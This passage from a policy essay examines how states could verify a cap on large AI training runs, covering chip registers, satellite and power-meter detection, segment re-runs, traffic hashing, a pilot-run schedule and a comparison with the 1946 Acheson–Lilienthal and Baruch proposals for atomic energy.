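Chips sold before the register began are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but around a million chips may be unaccounted for. Satellites can find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is too large for an ordinary building of the same size. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A state might be able to hide even a site with 100,000 H100s, though it would be difficult.

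These limits matter less in the five-developer example, because the runs are so large. If 200,000 H100s take four months to perform 1e27 FLOP, a secret run would need about 133,000 of them, drawing roughly 130 megawatts, to pass the old cap within the six-month wait. Reaching 3e27 FLOP in that time would take 400,000 H100s and roughly 400 megawatts. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 20 years to reach 3e27.

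A state could instead spread the run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that clusters of about 5,000 chips could train one model together. Reaching 3e27 FLOP in six months would take 80 such clusters, each with staff and electricity bills. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary espionage would have a fair chance of exposing the run because so many people would have to keep it secret. States can already use these methods, but Baker and colleagues note that their success depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

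### Measuring declared runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sorts training runs by the compute they use. Developers may do runs below 1e22 FLOP freely. They need approval for runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP. Inspectors monitor these runs and check that they use only approved methods. Under the draft treaty's text, a developer reports its training code and an estimate of the compute before starting, and 30 days without a reply count as approval. The monitoring body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

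An agreement with a cap of 1e27 could use the same system with higher limits. Inspectors would then have to watch other runs besides the pilot during the wait, to check that the five licensed developers, who may still train up to the old cap, do not exceed it.

One way to verify compliance is compute accounting, in which each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and when, and inspectors check that the missing chip-hours are too few for an illegal run. Suppose a developer has 300,000 chips like those that trained Astra and cannot account for a tenth of them. In six months, those 30,000 chips could perform about 5e26 FLOP, which is too little for a separate run above the old cap. But the developer could use them to continue training a model from 1e27 to 1.5e27. Inspectors therefore also have to check that finished models do not go back into training.

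Power meters could help show whether the register is accurate. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to recognise this pattern with a simple meter on the data centre's power supply. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

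Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only drastically varying the amount of work in each round succeeded. In its strongest form, this method concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, models trained this way needed about two to four times as much compute to learn equally well. However, all the detection figures come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can be mistaken for training.

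A meter can show that a data centre is training something, but not how large the run is. As long as other developers may train up to the old cap, a training signal from their data centres does not by itself show that they have exceeded it. A limit on the number of chips in one run, suggested earlier to discourage stockpiling, would give inspectors a second number to check.

### Re-running part of the work

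Inspectors can check the size and content of a declared run by repeating small parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026) describes the steps, though it is meant to detect research fraud rather than police a treaty. The developer divides the run into segments, saves the model at the start and end of each, and records which data it used. It then publishes a hash of these records, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them later. After the hash is published, a random draw decides which segments the checkers will repeat. They start from the saved model, train on the recorded data and check whether they get nearly the same result.

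Suppose a run of 3e27 FLOP has 10,000 segments and inspectors repeat 100 of them. If the developer had faked 5 per cent of the segments, the inspectors would find at least one fake more than 99 per cent of the time. If it had faked 1 per cent, they would find one about 63 per cent of the time. The check would take 3e25 FLOP, or about 12,000 H100s for two months. Checking five followers would take five times as much compute, although inspectors could spread the work out by checking segments while the runs were still under way.

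Repeating a segment requires the developer's model, code and data, so it has to be done in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues say nobody yet has a good test for data and code designed to fool such spot checks.

Another method is to monitor the data centre's connections to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all data entering or leaving. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility that checks whether it fits the declared work. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 such checks would find at least one false record about 96 per cent of the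 time. The device would not stop anyone from training a secret model inside the building, but it would make it hard to get the model out.

The proposal builds on earlier work, including *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which suggests drawing "digital perimeters" around a cluster of chips. Cankaya and colleagues have specified their device but not built it. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

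### Checking the tests and safeguards

Inspectors also have to know whether developers ran the tests they report. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board lists this among the things a verification system should be able to establish.

Examiners must first confirm that they have the right model, because a developer could submit a harmless one and withhold the real one. They can do this with a hash of the weights taken when training ends, if it matches both the training record and the model under examination. The test then has to run where the developer cannot alter the result and the examiners cannot copy the weights. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that allows only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state.

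None of this helps if the test itself is poor, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages. In the incidents at the testing firm Irregular, the test environment was open to the internet when it should have been closed. A hash could have proved which model took the test but would not have revealed the open connection, so somebody competent also has to inspect the environment.

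With a pilot, examiners from several states could build one test environment and run the tests themselves instead of relying on a developer's report. With five parallel runs, they must either do this five times or supervise the companies' own tests. Testing is probably the task where a pilot saves the most effort, although the saving ends when the followers' models need their own examination.

The table shows how far each method has come.

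| Method | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips stay in place | Possible now, with access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, espionage | Cheating of any kind | Possible now, reliability unclear |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use, weaker against concealment |
| Chip location software | Where chips are | In use, but not secure against states |
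| Power meters | Whether chips are training | Tested on simulated data |
| Re-running segments | Whether training records are genuine | Procedures exist, a trusted site does not |
| Hashing all network traffic | What enters and leaves | Design only |
| Protected testing on chips | Which model took the test | Early versions exist |

An agreement signed soon would depend mostly on people. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on the technology as a small group. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes switching chips off wherever inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing, and checking that they stay off. That would be expensive for developers who serve customers from the same buildings. With today's methods, the strongest practical argument for a pilot is that good inspectors are scarce and a single run needs fewer of them.

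### Six supervised runs against five

The table counts the supervised runs at the new level, with four months of training and two of examination as before.

| Arrangement | Supervised runs | Most at one time | Last model cleared in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five developers at once | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Pilot first, then all five | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| One of the five first, then the other four | 5 | 4 | 12 |
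| Pilot first, then at most two followers at a time | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Pilot first, followers adapt its model | 1 | 1 | Depends on the adapting |
| Pilot fails and nobody follows | 1 | 1 | None |

The ordinary pilot arrangement needs as many inspectors in month 6 as a parallel step needs in month 0, so states have six months to train them, with a real run to practise on. This is a considerable advantage if no international inspectorate exists yet, but a much smaller one at the third or fourth step.

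A failed pilot saves the work of supervising five runs, but pilots would have to fail quite often to make up for the extra run. The expected number of runs falls to five only if the step has a one-in-five chance of ending with the pilot. With the values used earlier for a shared hazard, that chance is about 8 per cent, and the expected number is 5.6.

Letting followers start two at a time keeps the workload low but makes the last developer wait until month 14. If followers adapt the pilot's model instead, inspectors still have to measure that work, because adapting a model is also training. Scher and colleagues recognise this by giving post-training its own limit, a tenth of the limit for a whole run.

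The pilot also makes violations easier to recognise. Until month 6, inspectors who find 250,000 chips training one model anywhere but at the pilot site have almost certainly found a violation, whoever holds a licence and whatever the model is for. After month 6, five developers may lawfully train at this scale. One of them could hide an illegal second run behind its legal one, or continue the legal one past the 3e27 limit, and only accurate measurement would reveal it. In a parallel step, inspectors face this difficulty from the first day.

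But a pilot does little about hidden data centres, and may give states more reason to build them, since a state gains more from a secret run while others have to wait. If hidden sites are the weakest point, as *How to Catch a GPU* concludes, both arrangements are about equally vulnerable to a state determined to cheat.

### Gathering the chips in fewer places

States could also make the work easier by reducing the number of places to inspect. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, and only this one requires states to gather their chips in such facilities.

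Gathering the chips would be a large project. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and 16 chips fit in a small room. A less ambitious rule would cover only clusters big enough to contribute to a run near the cap. It would exempt most companies, but it would also leave more small clusters outside the rule, which a state could secretly combine.

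Suppose the five developers did all their large runs in three jointly monitored data centres. A permanent team at each site would check the meters, the network and the chip register for every developer there. Supervising another run at the same site would add little work, so whether there was one run or five would matter much less. Inspectors could also cut the power to a whole site from one point if they lost track of what was running there.

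Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that, if the chips are allowed to exist, a state could expel the inspectors and start training at once, leaving the others little time to react. If states dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. States that plan to raise the cap cannot do this, because they need the chips. A pilot makes the problem somewhat worse for the host's neighbours, because one country then has a cluster large enough for the next level while the cap still restricts everyone else.

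### One authority for atomic energy

In 1946 the US government considered a similar choice for atomic energy, between inspecting national programmes and running the dangerous work jointly. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, led a committee on how to control atomic energy. Its advisers were led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, and included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, appeared in March.

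It argued that a treaty could not work if it banned bombs but left each country to run its own nuclear plants under inspection. Plants that prepare fuel for reactors can also prepare material for bombs, so inspectors would constantly have to judge a government's intentions. They would need to understand every process as well as the people who ran it, yet few gifted scientists would want to spend their careers as police. Each country would also suspect its rivals of using their plants to prepare to build a bomb.

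The report therefore proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Countries would keep only the safer activities, under licence. The authority's staff would know the technology because they would be developing it. If anyone found a national plant for enriching uranium, its existence alone would be a violation, whatever its owner claimed to be doing. The authority's plants would be in several countries, so that no state could seize them all.

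This argument applies to a pilot run for six months but would apply to an exclusive project permanently. In both fields, its weakness is that the line between dangerous and safe work can move. The report relied partly on the hope that chemists could make nuclear fuel unsuitable for bombs, which proved too optimistic. In AI, better algorithms keep moving the line.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The US would give up its bombs only in later stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed before controls began. It also refused to give up its veto, disliked having foreign inspectors move around the country, and expected the US and its friends to dominate the authority. In July, during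 the talks, the US tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.

The UN's atomic commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But it could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether Stalin, who already had a bomb programme, would have accepted any plan.

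The disagreement about order would recur in a compute agreement. China would have little reason to open its data centres to inspectors while American developers continued to train above the cap. Inspections should therefore begin on the same day everywhere, before the pilot starts. A temporary pilot would also require less of states than the Baruch Plan, because they would give up a type of run for six months rather than a whole industry permanently.

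Later history gives some support to inspection as well. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected national nuclear plants for decades, which is roughly the system that Acheson and Lilienthal expected to fail. The agency missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, but few countries have built bombs. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one as a possible guide for AI. The agency's record weakens the case for an exclusive project more than the case for a pilot, which would be inspected like any other run.

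### What inspectors would learn

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a good verification system lets one state see that another is obeying the rules while both keep their most important secrets. For AI companies, these secrets include the weights, the training data and the methods that make training efficient. An inspector would learn little about them by counting chips, but could learn a method worth months of progress by reading the training code.

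Hashes can reduce what inspectors have to see. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a system in which a developer commits to its training algorithm in advance, and a check then shows whether each model update followed it, without inspectors having to see the algorithm. If an agreement cleared only the pilot's method, a matching hash could also show that a follower used the same algorithm. However, even a trivial change to the code produces a different hash, so somebody would still have to decide which changes matter.

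Until such tools are ready, foreign inspectors at five company sites would probably see some trade secrets, and the companies would resist. A pilot has fewer secrets to protect from inspectors, because it belongs to the states that send them. But it still needs training methods from somewhere, and a company that contributed its best ones would reveal them to competitors.

The risk of theft depends on how easily thieves could get a model out, as well as how many models there are to steal. Suppose a model has 5 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. If guards could limit unexplained outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying the model over the network would take 58 days. That limit would be realistic for a pilot that serves no customers, because it has almost no reason to send data out. A company that serves millions of customers from the building where it keeps its model sends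 out far more data, and a thief could hide a copy in it.

The pilot's main weakness is that engineers from several states would work near the same weights, and some of them might also work for their own intelligence services. The pilot's model would also be worth more to a thief than one of five equal models in a parallel step. The shared site would therefore need stricter rules about who may access the weights than any of the five companies has to follow.
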